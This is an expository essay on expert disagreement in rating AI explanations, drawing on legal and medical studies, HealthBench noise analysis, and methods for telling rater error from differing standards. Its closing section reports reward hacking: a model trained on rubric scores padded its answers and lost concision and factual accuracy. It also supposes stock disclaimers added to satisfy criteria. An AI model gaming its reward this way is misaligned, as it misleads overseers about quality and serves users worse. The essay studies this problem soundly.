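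Flammer describes older surveys in Michigan, Florida and Louisiana in which judges compared six pairs of short passages and preferred the plain version 82% to 86% of the time. Support for plain language was lower in his own study, where judges read a longer extract and chose the more persuasive version. Because both the texts and the question changed, the comparison does not show how much the context mattered, but it fits his suspicion that people who compare isolated sentences think about which one they ought to prefer. He also cites a study in which college English teachers graded papers with complicated sentences higher than simply written ones. A developer who asks experts for rules should therefore also ask them to choose between complete explanations, and check whether their choices follow the rules.

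### Commas, margins and reasons

Ross Guberman surveyed thousands of judges, from state trial courts to the US Supreme Court. He published some of the results on his site, Legal Writing Pro, to promote an editing tool that incorporates them. The judges' answers on matters of form range from near-consensus to an even three-way split.

| Question | First option | Second option | Don't care |
|---|---|---|---|
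| Citations in the text, or in footnotes? | 78% | 12% | 10% |
| Two spaces after a full stop, or one? | 62% | 21% | 17% |
| Oxford comma, or none? | 56% | 21% | 23% |
| Contractions acceptable, or not? | 42% | 37% | 21% |
| Justified right margin, or ragged? | 35% | 31% | 34% |

Most of these preferences don't affect what an explanation contains. If a panel disagrees about margins, a developer can pick a default or let the user choose without making the answer harder to understand. Contractions don't affect the content either, but they provoke stronger feelings. Guberman remarks that the judges who dislike contractions dislike them intensely, and several of Flammer's judges who preferred the informal version still complained about its contractions. A rater who feels that strongly could mark down a sound explanation for using them.

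Guberman's judges also wanted fewer quotations, no irrelevant dates, and an introduction that lists the reasons for granting what the lawyer asks. He gives no percentages for these preferences, so they may have been less widely shared than his advice implies. But these preferences about content are the ones that resemble explanation norms, and they fit Miller's conclusion that people want a few well-chosen causes.

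In *What's the Difference?*, Lewis (2005) reported how 138 appeal judges in New England, New York and the Mountain West answered 86 questions that mixed the two kinds of preference. He asked, for example, whether a brief should put its most persuasive arguments first, whether a citation without a page number made judges doubt that the source supported the claim, and whether they liked comb binding. The judges answered most questions on a five-point scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", and Lewis plotted the average for about 22 federal judges beside the average for about 116 state judges.

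Averages like these can show whether federal and state judges differ, but not whether the judges within each group agree. An average of 3 could mean that every judge was indifferent, or that half strongly agreed and half strongly disagreed. A spec writer needs to know which, because if the judges are indifferent, the developer is free to choose, but if they are split, some will dislike any choice.

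These surveys concern style and arrangement much more than the merits, and judges themselves distinguished the two. One federal appeals judge told Flammer that style was unlikely to persuade, and that a handwritten brief from someone without a lawyer had succeeded in that court.

### Counterfactual explanations in court

Judges agreed much more closely about one form of AI explanation, but only in finding no use for it. A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have changed a model's output. If *x* is the real case, *f* is the model and *y′* is a different output, the explanation is the altered case *x′* that solves

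$$\arg\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') = y'$$

where *d* measures how far the altered case lies from the real one. This is close to what the norm "say what would change this conclusion" requires when the conclusion comes from a model.

Yacoby, Green and colleagues (2022), in *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?*, showed such explanations to eight sitting judges in two US states. All eight already used the Public Safety Assessment, a tool that scores defendants from 1 to 6 on their risk of missing a court date and on their risk of rearrest before trial. A table converts the scores into a recommendation, which in this study ran from A, the least restrictive form of release, to F. The judges thought aloud while deciding the cases of invented defendants, which were based on real cases from Iowa. They first decided with only the recommendation. They then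 saw which single changes to the defendant's record would have made the recommendation stricter or more lenient, and could revise their decision.

At first the judges took the hypothetical changes for real ones. When an explanation described a defendant with one missed court date instead of two, a judge concluded that he had missed only one. Explanations that listed changes in both directions baffled judges who read them this way, and one declared an impasse because the same man could not have both a better and a worse record. Others asked what the new pending charge was, though there was none. Yacoby and colleagues point out that this could be dangerous in a real court, where a judge might detain someone over an imaginary conviction.

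Once the judges understood that the changes were hypothetical, they ignored them, since their job was to decide about the actual defendant. Yacoby and colleagues wondered whether poor instructions were to blame, so they gave the last four judges a live presentation on what the explanations meant and how to use them. Nearly all of these judges could then explain the idea back to the researchers, but they used it no more than the first four had.

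Yacoby and colleagues suspect that legal training is the reason. Judges constantly ask whether an injury would have happened if the defendant had acted differently, but not what they would decide if the defendant had a different past. The explanations also showed how easily the model's recommendation would change, while the judges were asking about a person. Martens and colleagues describe the same confusion in the credit example, but here the people confused were experts in weighing reasons.

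Another, simpler reason may be that some judges give the tool's recommendations little weight, so they have little to gain from learning how fragile those recommendations are. Several said they paid more attention to the charge and the defendant's record than to the risk scores, and one said that judges there spent little time on the tool. However, some of the same judges described deferring to the tool when a score was extreme or close to their own view, so they may have underestimated its influence.

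One judge saw two possible uses. If a single factor moved the recommendation several steps, that would raise doubts about "the underlying math". A sensitive factor could also show what to ask about at a hearing, such as why the defendant had missed court two years earlier and whether his life had changed since. This second use suggests a different wording for the norm. "The recommendation depends on his second missed court date, so find out why he missed it" gives the judge a question to pursue about the actual defendant, while "With one missed court date, the recommendation would be B" invites the misreading. Yacoby and colleagues did not test such wording, and they tried only one way of displaying the changes. Their result is a reason for caution about giving judges this form of explanation, but eight judges are too few to rule it out.

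### What credit explanations left out

A counterfactual is more useful to a loan applicant than to a judge, because the applicant may be able to ask for a smaller loan or pay off a debt. Lawyers have another purpose when they check whether a bank has explained itself properly. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) asked legal experts to assess explanations of automated credit decisions under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The researchers analysed nine questionnaires, which the experts answered as if they were the bank's legal adviser, and six follow-up interviews.

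The experts saw explanations from three methods. SHAP gives each fact about the applicant a positive or negative number for its contribution to the model's output. DiCE produces examples of similar applicants who would have received the opposite decision. LORE gives a rule that led to the decision and another that would have reversed it. The experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information, and State and colleagues could not say that any of the three complied with the GDPR.

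The experts' views on how far an explanation complied depended closely on whether it would help the applicant exercise her rights. Where the GDPR allows a fully automated decision with serious effects, it gives people the right to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Scholars dispute whether it also creates a right to an explanation, because that phrase appears only in a recital, which is part of the preamble rather than the binding articles. State and colleagues argue that people must be owed some explanation because they cannot contest a decision without understanding it.

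Guidance from European data protection authorities, which State and colleagues cite, recommends telling people which categories of data went into a decision, why those categories are relevant and how the organisation built the profile it used. A SHAP value can show an applicant how much her job history counted against her, but not the bank's reasons for counting job history at all, which she would need to dispute.

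The bank may not want to provide them. State and colleagues discuss the conflict between its interests and the customer's, and the GDPR's recitals give some protection to trade secrets. Two legal advisers who read the law the same way could therefore judge the same explanation differently if one is thinking of the bank's exposure and the other of the customer's appeal. The study can identify such considerations, but it has too few participants to measure how often lawyers disagree about them.

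### Which facts explain a ruling?

Court cases allow a more direct comparison, because lawyers can mark the facts that they think account for the outcome. *From Dissonance to Insights* (Xu et al.) compared two international human rights law experts' markings of cases from the European Court of Human Rights and found only weak agreement. Earlier research on explaining the outcomes of these cases had treated a single expert's markings as the correct answer.

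In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) examined whether a legal expert would accept passages selected by another expert or by an automated method. They trained a language model to predict from the facts of a case whether the Court found a violation of human rights. Two automated methods, MaRC and ISR, then selected the passages that most influenced the model's predictions. For the same ten cases, a lawyer called Expert A selected the passages that supported the violation the Court had found. A second lawyer, Expert B, read each set of passages without the rest of the case and judged whether they supported a finding of violation and whether they were enough to conclude that one had occurred.

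Expert B rejected ISR's passages on both questions in nine of the ten cases, and MaRC's in seven. Namazov and colleagues describe Expert A's passages as "far more sufficient" than the machine-selected ones, but that comparison does not measure how often Expert B fully accepted Expert A's choices.

The machine selections failed mainly because they were unreadable. They included fragments such as "stated that, based", stray dates and clauses cut off just before the important word. Expert A chose whole paragraphs or long unbroken stretches and kept events in order, which matters in cases about whether a trial was fair. Expert A also used fewer passages, 91 across the ten cases compared with 168 for MaRC and 108 for ISR. The study therefore strongly supports a modest norm, that an explanation should quote complete and intelligible passages. It provides much less evidence about whether the model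 and the lawyers relied on different legal grounds, because a lawyer can't assess legal grounds from broken phrases.

An unreadable fragment can still be faithful to the model. MaRC did best on the automated tests of faithfulness. It scored 0.61 on the test that shows the model only the selected passages, compared with 0.25 for passages chosen at random. The model may have based its predictions on scraps of text. If so, replacing the fragments with well-chosen paragraphs would please Expert B but misrepresent how the model made its predictions.

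Namazov and colleagues also measured agreement among the four legal experts who wrote the guidelines for Expert B. The four had already labelled twelve pilot decisions over several rounds, meeting to settle their differences and revise the instructions. They then judged individual passages from five further cases. The majority found only 13 of 159 passages from MaRC and 8 of 170 from ISR supportive. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.73 for MaRC's passages, above the usual threshold of 0.67, and 0.53 for ISR's, below it. Yet a rough calculation from the majority labels puts raw agreement at about 96% for both. ISR's alpha is lower largely because fewer of its passages were supportive, which left fewer chances to show agreement about them.

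Lawyers may therefore find it easier to agree on whether a given passage supports a conclusion than on which passages to select. The two studies differ in too many ways to prove this, and the four experts had practised together on material that was often gibberish. But it is plausible, because a case can contain several adequate sets of reasons. If so, a developer who compares an AI's explanation with one expert's reference answer will reject some explanations that the same expert would have accepted.

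### One ranking, three sets of scores

Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, had people score complete legal arguments instead of fragments. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 received the facts of recent freedom-of-expression cases from the same court, predicted the result and argued for it, using one of three prompts. The first gave no guidance on how to reason. The second contained an expert's description of the four steps the Court follows: whether the state interfered with the applicant's expression, and whether the interference was lawful, had a legitimate aim, and was necessary and proportionate. For the third, the model worked out its own steps from the Court's official guide.

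Three senior law students with extensive training in the Court's case law read the arguments in pairs, alongside the Court's own reasoning. An expert supervised them, but they were not independent experts. For each argument, they recorded whether each of the four steps was present, how thoroughly it was done and how concise the argument was overall.

| Judgement | Raw agreement | Chance-corrected agreement |
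|---|---|---|
| Is the step present? | 97% identical | 0.14 (Fleiss' kappa) |
| How thorough is the step, from 1 to 5? | 87% within one point | 0.09 (Krippendorff's alpha) |
| How concise is the argument, from 1 to 5? | 91% within one point | 0.11 (Krippendorff's alpha) |

Raina and colleagues regard this as strong agreement and attribute the low corrected figures to ratings bunched at the top of the scale. For the presence of steps, that explanation is incomplete. The three students disagreed about 11 of the 240 steps they checked, and the published kappa implies that they marked a step "missing" only 13 times in 720 judgements. Each disputed step needs at least one of those marks, which leaves too few for all three students to have marked any step missing. They agreed that nearly all the steps were present, but never that one was missing. Lamb's reviewers showed the same pattern with unsafe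 medical notes.

Bunching explains less for thoroughness. An alpha of 0.09 means that the students' disagreement was 91% as large as it would have been if someone had shuffled their scores among the arguments. The students' scores were within a point of each other 87% of the time, but shuffled scores would have been that close almost as often. The scores did vary, with a standard deviation of 0.8 to 1.1 points depending on the prompt, but the students mostly disagreed about which arguments deserved high or low marks.

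Even so, all three ranked the prompts in the same order: the expert's steps first, the official guide second and no guidance last. The average thoroughness scores were 4.45, 4.22 and 3.95. Averaging makes this possible. Each student gave about 80 thoroughness scores per prompt, and if the errors in those scores are independent, a standard deviation of 0.9 for one score shrinks to

$$\frac{0.9}{\sqrt{80}} \approx 0.1$$

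for the average. A difference of half a point between the best and worst prompts then stands out, even though any single score says little. Three people ranking at random would all produce the same order only once in 36 tries, so the agreement probably reflects a real difference between the prompts.

That difference may not amount to better reasoning in general. The students graded the arguments on the same four steps that the expert's prompt had spelled out, which gave that prompt an obvious advantage. The thoroughness of an argument also had almost no correlation with whether its prediction was correct (0.08). Within these limits, the ranking is useful to a developer choosing between prompts, but the individual scores would be a poor basis for deciding which explanation to show a user or which of two answers to reward in training.

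Raters can disagree even when they compare explanations directly instead of scoring them. The hospital specialists in the study by Yeo and colleagues compared explanations in pairs and still agreed very little about particular pairs. The law students also saw their arguments in pairs. In both studies, the raters shared a preference between ways of producing explanations, but it was visible only after many cases.

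Raina and colleagues had three language models grade the same arguments. These LLM judges agreed with one another on thoroughness more than the students did, with an alpha of 0.41, but their scores correlated only weakly with the students' average, at 0.16 to 0.33. Raina and colleagues conclude that the models share a pattern of their own and cannot replace human graders. The conclusion is reasonable, but the students' noise accounts for part of the gap. If alpha approximates the reliability of a single student, the reliability of the average of three is

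$$\frac{3 \times 0.09}{1 + 2 \times 0.09} \approx 0.23$$

Even a judge that knew the true quality of every argument would then correlate with that average at only about $\sqrt{0.23}$, or 0.48. A correlation of 0.33 looks considerably better compared with that maximum. Developers should check how well experts agree with each other before rejecting an LLM judge for failing to match them.

### Firm conclusions and uncertain ones

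Lawyers could disagree with other professions about whether an explanation must reach a firm conclusion at each step, as one case in the study by Raina and colleagues shows. In *Tergek v Türkiye*, which concerned printouts and photocopies sent to a prisoner, GPT-5.4 followed the expert's steps and concluded that the facts "strongly" supported a finding that the interference was unlawful. It received a low score for vagueness. The Court always reaches a firm conclusion at this step, because an unlawful interference is a violation and the analysis can stop there. GPT-5.4 instead continued to the next step as if the interference were lawful.

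Yet the caution had some basis, because the Court treated the interference as lawful when neither side disputed it, and the model had not seen the parties' submissions. The epilepsy physicians in the study by Liedeker and colleagues, who found information about certainty lacking, might have welcomed a hedge here. A spec with only a rule to express uncertainty would lead to more answers like this one, while requiring only firm conclusions would hide the fact that information was missing. A model could satisfy both requirements by stating its conclusion at each step and then naming the fact it depends on: "The interference was unlawful, unless the applicant accepts that it had a basis in national law."

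## Is the disagreement error, missing information or a difference in standards?

GPT-5.4 lost marks for vagueness when it hedged about the prisoner's printouts in *Tergek v Türkiye*. Suppose a second lawyer had praised the same passage. The disagreement might come from an error, if one of the two misread the passage; from missing information, if they made different assumptions about what the parties had told the Court; or from a difference in standards, if they agreed on every fact but wanted different things from a legal explanation.

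The cause of a disagreement determines what a developer should do about it. If a rater made an error, the developer should correct it. If the raters lacked information, they need more facts or a clearer criterion. If they hold different standards, neither side is mistaken, so the developer has to record both views or choose one openly. Confusing errors with differences in standards will lead a developer either to discard a view that many competent doctors hold or to write raters' careless mistakes into the spec.

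Existing taxonomies only partly help to tell these causes apart. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) traces disagreement to the data, the task or the raters, and Xu and colleagues adapted similar categories to lawyers who mark the facts behind a ruling. But errors and preferences both fall under the raters, even though they need opposite treatment.

Ordinary raters' mistakes seem to explain only a minority of their disagreements. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) read samples of disputed comparisons from two large collections of ratings of AI answers. They found that errors in the answers, which some raters may have missed or minded less, contributed to 14% of the disputes in one collection and 24% in the other. Length contributed to 38% and 44%, and an unclear request to 20% and 22% (a dispute could have several causes). However, the researchers inferred these causes from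 the answers without asking the raters, and they agreed only moderately with one another (kappas of 0.59 and 0.58).

### Three kinds of noise

Researchers can also sort disagreement by its statistical pattern, which is easier to measure than its cause. The usual terms come from *Noise*, a book by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein.

Level noise means one rater is consistently harsher than another. On a University of Chicago podcast with Sunstein, the host cited a study in which one judge admitted 5% of asylum seekers and another admitted 88%.

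Pattern noise means that raters differ case by case. Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues (2025), in *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making*, imagine a doctor who once missed an important diagnosis in a farmer and now orders an angiogram, an X-ray of the heart's arteries, for every farmer with chest pain. He orders angiograms for different patients than his colleagues do, though not necessarily more of them overall.

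Occasion noise means that the same rater differs from day to day. Dlugos and colleagues describe a study that asked surgeons about the same 19 cases twice. In 12 of the cases, at least a fifth of the answers changed. Pathologists who re-read breast biopsies after six months matched their own earlier diagnosis 92% of the time for invasive cancer but only 53% for atypia, which is abnormal but benign tissue, according to figures in *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies*. (The book classes occasion noise as the passing part of pattern noise. Here, "pattern noise" means only the part that recurs.)

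Occasion noise, where a rater judges the same explanation differently a month later, can't be a difference in standards, because the rater's standards presumably haven't changed. But steady differences between raters are not always differences in standards, since a rater who misunderstands a criterion will probably misunderstand it every day.

Kahneman told Nesterak, in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, that noise is "unwanted variability", and that nobody wants all film reviewers to be identical. He was mainly concerned with organisations that want to speak with one voice. A developer with a single spec is partly in that position. But if two experts consistently hold different views, the developer has no grounds for calling either view noise until it has chosen a standard.

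### What physicians' grades in HealthBench show

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) is the largest analysis of this kind. HealthBench is OpenAI's set of health conversations with AI answers that physicians graded. The paper analyses 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on whether an answer met one of 34 criteria, which cover matters such as emergency referrals and hedging. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the 29,511 cases, each of which pairs one answer with one criterion. Since 94.1% of cases had only two graders, most of these disagreements are one against one.

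Borgohain and Mariathas divided the variance in the grades among three sources.

| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Which physician gave the grade | 2.4% |
| Which criterion it was | 15.8% |
| Everything else | 81.8% |

The researchers then tried to explain why physicians split, with little success. The criterion accounted for only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in disagreement. None of the 300 pairs of medical specialties differed reliably. A statistical model that used features such as the length of the answer and the wording of the criterion scored 0.58 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5, and one that used numerical representations of the text's meaning scored 0.485. Physicians split more often over answers of middling quality, but this is partly a result of the method, because the researchers measured quality by the same physicians' grades.

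The 2.4% figure does rule out large differences in overall strictness. It implies a standard deviation of about 0.066, so roughly two-thirds of the physicians had pass rates within seven percentage points of the average of about 76%. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 points. A developer would therefore gain almost nothing from correcting these grades for each physician's overall strictness.

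### What is in the other 81.8%?

Borgohain and Mariathas describe the remainder as pattern noise plus occasion noise. It contains something else as well, which is easier to see with the grade that physician *p* gives to case *c* written as a sum:

$$y_{pc} = \mu + q_c + s_p + t_{pc} + e_{pc}$$

Here *μ* is the average grade and *q* is what all physicians see in the case. The other terms are the physician's overall leniency *s* (level noise), the physician's lasting reaction to this kind of case *t* (pattern noise) and chance variation on the day *e* (occasion noise). The analysis had a term for the physician and one for the criterion, but none for the case. The remainder therefore also included the difference between an answer that clearly met a criterion and one that clearly failed it, even when every physician agreed about both.

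The rate of disagreement gives a rough idea of how much this matters. For yes-or-no grades, the variance among physicians grading the same case is half the rate at which pairs of them disagree. Pairs disagreed about 22% of the time, so that variance is about 0.11, or 61% of the total variance of 0.18. The other 39% comes from differences between cases that physicians agree on. The criterion accounts for at most 15.8 points of that 39%, so at least 23 points of the 81.8% are not disagreement between physicians.

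That still leaves over half of the total variance as disagreement that has nothing to do with overall strictness. It might consist of lasting differences in how physicians judge particular answers, or of chance. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that chance could account for 20% to 40% of the remainder, based on the pathologists' results for atypia, but no physician in HealthBench graded the same case twice. If some had, the calculation would be simple:

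$$\frac{D_{\text{same}}}{D_{\text{different}}} = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(e)}{\operatorname{Var}(s)+\operatorname{Var}(t)+\operatorname{Var}(e)}$$

To estimate how much of the disagreement is due to chance, divide the rate at which physicians disagree with their own earlier grades by the rate at which they disagree with each other. If physicians reversed 11% of their own grades, chance would account for half of the 22% disagreement. If they reversed 2%, nearly all of it would reflect consistent differences between physicians. This assumes they don't remember their first grades.

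The existing data show one sign of steady differences between physicians. When Borgohain and Mariathas added a term for how each physician treats each criterion, the share of variance attributed to the criterion fell by half. That half, about 8% of the total variance, apparently comes from physicians who are strict about some criteria and lenient about others. A difference in standards would be expected to appear in this share, which is more than three times the share for overall strictness.

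A study of scientists suggests a way to look for more of these patterns without repeated grading. In *Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment*, Ward, Jones and Bornmann (2026) analysed 239,521 ratings of biomedical papers by 12,649 experts, who had also given the papers labels such as "New Finding" and "Good for Teaching". When the analysis allowed each expert to value these features differently, they attributed 61% of the variance in ratings to the experts and 7% to the papers and their journals. When they shuffled the features at random among the ratings, the part due to individual weighting fell from 49% to 0.6%.

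So some of what looked like random variation was probably lasting preference. But the 61% figure is doubtful. By the study's own measure, the whole model explains 42% of the variance, which does not fit with 61% plus 7%. In a simpler model without individual weightings, experts, papers and journals already accounted for 40%. The experts also assigned the tags themselves, so an expert who liked a paper may have been more willing to call it a new finding. The study shows that individual weightings exist but does not reliably estimate their size.

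### Why the psychiatrists look different

The HealthBench figure of 2.4% could hide disagreement like that among the three psychiatrists discussed earlier, whose differences were large and steady. Psychiatrists B and C were about equally strict overall, but about different things, so an analysis with one term for each psychiatrist's overall strictness would have found almost no difference between them.

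The small number of raters also matters, because without C the largest gap between two psychiatrists' average scores on any factor would have been 0.66 points instead of 1.69. Three raters can show that such a difference exists but not how common it is. In a panel of 186 physicians, one person with C's views on disclaimers would barely change the figures, while 60 would produce a visible split over that criterion.

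The kind of criterion probably explains the rest of the contrast. HealthBench physicians answered yes or no about a stated criterion, while the psychiatrists scored broad qualities such as empathy from 1 to 5. HealthBench's alpha is roughly 0.38 by the method used for the variance above, while the psychiatrists' alphas ranged from −0.203 to 0.209.

Two other medical studies fit this explanation. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), ten physicians judged whether AI answers to clinical questions were correct, with a mean kappa of 0.61. In *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026), six senior diabetes clinicians scored the quality of counselling answers, with three clinicians per answer. The ICC for the average of three clinicians ranged from 0.223 for clinical accuracy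 to 0.590 for both empathy and actionability. This implies an ICC of about 0.09 to 0.32 for a single clinician, almost the same range as for the smaller panel of psychiatrists.

Clinical accuracy had the lowest ICC in the diabetes study, so a factual subject does not guarantee agreement. The type of scale and the range of answer quality may matter more. Physicians in the German study marked only 14% to 17% of two small models' answers correct, so they had many clear failures to agree on. The diabetes answers may all have been reasonably accurate, which would have left raters with only fine distinctions to judge.

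### When information is missing

In a separate group process, physicians had classified each prompt in part of HealthBench by the kind of uncertainty it contained. Borgohain and Mariathas compared how often the graders disagreed on each kind.

| Uncertainty in the prompt | Cases | Graders split |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Genuine medical uncertainty only | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

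Missing information was associated with twice as much disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. The second result is surprising, but physicians may still disagree about medicine's open questions. They were grading answers against criteria, and two physicians who would choose different treatments can still agree that an answer described the evidence as unclear.

Borgohain and Mariathas point out that these categories explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. But if filling every gap brought the 28.0% disagreement rate down to 13.2%, disagreement across all three groups would fall from 19.2% to 13.3%, removing almost a third of the splits.

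That is a best case, because nobody filled the gaps and asked the physicians to grade again. The incomplete prompts may also differ from the others in other respects, including the criteria that applied to them. Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) did supply context in *Contextualized Evaluations*, but their raters were recruited online and were not experts. The raters compared pairs of AI answers to questions such as "Is coffee good for you?" Some also saw invented details about the user, such as whether the person had high blood pressure.

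When only the raters saw the details, the share of votes that matched the majority rose by 3 to 5 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance. When the AI models had also seen the details before answering, the share rose by 3 to 9 points, and only the largest increase was statistically significant. Raters who saw the details also had to check whether each answer accounted for every detail, so the checking may have raised agreement as much as the details did.

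Missing context could also explain some of the psychiatrists' disagreements. Psychiatrist B said that scoring a reply meant imagining who would receive it, and added, "I might imagine a different person than you do." *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* attributes the three psychiatrists' disagreement to differences in clinical philosophy, but B's remark suggests that some of it would disappear if the raters knew the user's age, history and support at home.

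Criteria can have gaps too. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), two groups of physicians independently made 82,500 decisions about whether answers met rubric items. Low-agreement cases often involved plausible answers that left something implicit, such as when to seek emergency care or how to follow up. A rubric could settle many of these by specifying whether an implied warning counts.

Developers can give raters the missing facts, but users will still leave them out. When someone asks about coffee without mentioning their blood pressure, a model can ask about it, make an assumption or cover both possibilities. Physicians may all notice the omission and still disagree about which of these the model should do. Adding context would then remove the disagreement from the ratings, but the model would still have no norm for handling the incomplete questions it will receive.

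### Criteria with a right answer

Some criteria leave no room for a difference in standards. In *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026) give the example of an AI scribe that writes up a patient's visit. The doctor has told the patient to seek emergency care if the chest pain returns. If two clinicians disagree about whether the note kept that instruction, one of them has made an error, and adjudication (a further review) should find it. Clinicians can, however, defend different answers about whether the note is complete enough, and Abou Mrad and colleagues would keep that disagreement as information.

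The distinction changes how a developer should test an LLM judge. If the criterion has a right answer, the developer can count how often the judge gets it wrong. If clinicians defensibly differ, the developer should report where the judge falls within their range of opinions. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite an audit of 124 urology consultations in which three urologists barely agreed on which of an AI auditor's warnings were meaningful. The auditor's measured accuracy therefore depended on which urologist's opinion the researchers treated as correct.

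One criterion can contain both kinds of question. A criterion about disclaimers can cover both whether a reply included one and whether it needed one. Anyone can check whether the disclaimer is there by reading the reply, but whether it was needed depends on what a chatbot owes its users. Even the scribe example can become less clear. If the note tells the patient to come back if symptoms get worse, people could disagree about whether it kept the instruction about chest pain. The developer can give that question a right answer, but only by deciding what counts as keeping the instruction.

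*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* argues that adjudication may not suit mental health replies, because no correct answer exists for discussion to uncover and long discussion could produce conformity instead of independent judgement. These are good reasons not to force a consensus. But the psychiatrists never discussed the disputed replies after scoring them, so nobody knows how many of their disagreements a short conversation would have resolved.

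### Finding the cause

*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) tested a method for separating errors from other disagreements without forcing people to agree. Four annotators read 500 pairs of sentences and judged whether the first made the second true, made it false or left it open. They wrote a one-sentence reason for each judgment. At least a month later, they read everyone's reasons, including their own, with the names removed, and judged whether each one made sense.

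The annotators rejected 11% of their own reasons. Removing the labels they had given but no longer supported raised agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, from 0.35 to 0.50. Keeping only labels that a majority of the other annotators accepted raised it to 0.69, but part of that increase is automatic because the procedure removes unpopular views. Even after the annotators withdrew their own errors, the average item kept 1.5 different labels.

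A withdrawn reason can be hard to interpret, because the annotator may have noticed a slip or been persuaded by someone else's reason. In one example, an annotator saw a contradiction between the statement that the price of newspaper inserts "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents" and a second statement that they can cost as much as $5. A month later, the annotator rejected this reasoning because a low minimum does not set a maximum, but two colleagues still accepted it.

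A developer could adapt this method to explanations. Suppose two family doctors disagree about whether an AI's explanation of a two-week cough adequately describes what would change the AI's conclusion. The developer would keep their original grades and first supply missing information, such as the patient's age and whether he smokes, then clarify the criterion if the doctors seemed to interpret it differently. After a month or more, both doctors would grade the explanation again without seeing any earlier grades.

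This step needs a comparison group because many disagreements disappear by themselves. Suppose two doctors share the same standard and each slips at random on 10% of explanations. They will disagree on 18% of the explanations. If they regrade those without any added context, they will agree on 82% of them. The developer should therefore give the extra context for a random half of the disputed explanations, and credit the context only with how much more the doctors agree on that half than on the other. The second round should also include some explanations the doctors agreed on, since both may have made the same mistake.

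The doctors would then write down their reasons and judge each other's reasons anonymously, as the annotators did. They should talk only after that, because an advisory panel could follow whoever speaks first. Sunstein describes a similar effect in an experiment where the same songs became popular in some groups and failed in others, largely depending on which ones got early downloads. A final round of private grades would show whether the discussion had changed anyone's mind, and the developer could then classify each disagreement.

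| Result | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rises more in the half with added context | Missing information | Give raters the context, reword the criterion and write a norm for incomplete questions |
| A doctor's grade changes although nothing was added | Occasion noise | Collect more grades for each explanation |
| A doctor rejects his or her own earlier reason | Slip, or persuasion by a better reason | Correct the grade and keep the original |
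| The doctors understand the criterion differently | Unclear wording | Reword it and grade again |
| Each understands the other's reason and keeps the same grade | Difference in standards | Record both views, or choose one openly |

In the cough example, one doctor might pass the explanation because it tells the patient to come back if he is worried, while the other might fail it because it names no particular symptom. If both doctors know the patient's circumstances, read the criterion the same way and keep their grades after discussing them, they probably differ about how specific a warning should be.

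The process is too slow to use on every disputed grade. HealthBench alone has more than 6,600 split cases, so a developer would have to use a sample, with enough cases for each criterion to show whether the same doctors keep taking the same sides. The final category is also provisional, because two people can still misunderstand each other after a long conversation. The developer can check it by giving the doctors new explanations to grade, some with a general warning and some with specific symptoms. If the doctors differ in their standards, the reasons they gave for their old grades should predict their new ones.

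## What happens when one expert's style becomes the standard?

Two family doctors may disagree about what to tell a patient with a two-week cough. One is happy with "come back if you're worried", while the other wants to name the symptoms to watch for. A developer can record both views or choose one. Often, though, one doctor's habits become the standard without anyone choosing them, because the developer hired that doctor to write the rubric or used her best answer as the reference.

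One expert's style can become the standard if she writes the whole rubric, supplies the model answer, provides most of the ratings, or writes the comments that an LLM judge learns from. Each affects the trained model differently, and the evidence is better for some than for others.

### One author writes the rubric

Suppose the second doctor awards points for mentioning breathlessness, a returning fever and coughing up blood, because she warns her own patients about them. The model learns to list all three, perhaps even in answers about hay fever. Its rubric scores rise, but people who read the answers without the rubric may find them long-winded.

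In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured a gap of this kind. They trained a small open model on medical questions, with rubric scores as the reward, and had three leading models compare its answers with those of the original version. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. On seven-point scales, training raised ratings for completeness by 1.07 points but lowered those for conciseness by 2.91 and factual correctness by 0.85. About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain, and very little to errors or padding.

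Those rubrics were generated automatically, so the result shows the effect of training against an incomplete list of criteria, not against one person's taste. A single author's list would also be incomplete, but its gaps would reflect that author's preferences. Shan and Shao point out that a model can satisfy a criterion about consulting a healthcare provider by adding a stock sentence. If Psychiatrist C, who wanted every reply to disclose that it came from an AI, had written the mental health rubric alone, the trained model would probably have ended every reply with a disclaimer.

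*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes scoring answers on a random part of the rubric at each training step, so a model can't rely on a fixed template. This may reduce padding, but it can't correct the rubric writer's slant, because every part of the rubric still comes from the same person.

The weights a rubric's author chooses can matter less than they appear to. *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (Park and Han, 2026) analysed a 100-point rubric that three Korean language and literature students had helped to build and then used to score 30 school essays. The rubric gave expression 50 of the 100 points, compared with 10 of 45 in the national framework it drew on. LLM essays beat the pupils' essays by 18.35 points on average. The gap would still have been about 19 points if expression had carried its national share and content and organisation had divided the rest in the same proportion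 as before, because the LLM essays led in all three.

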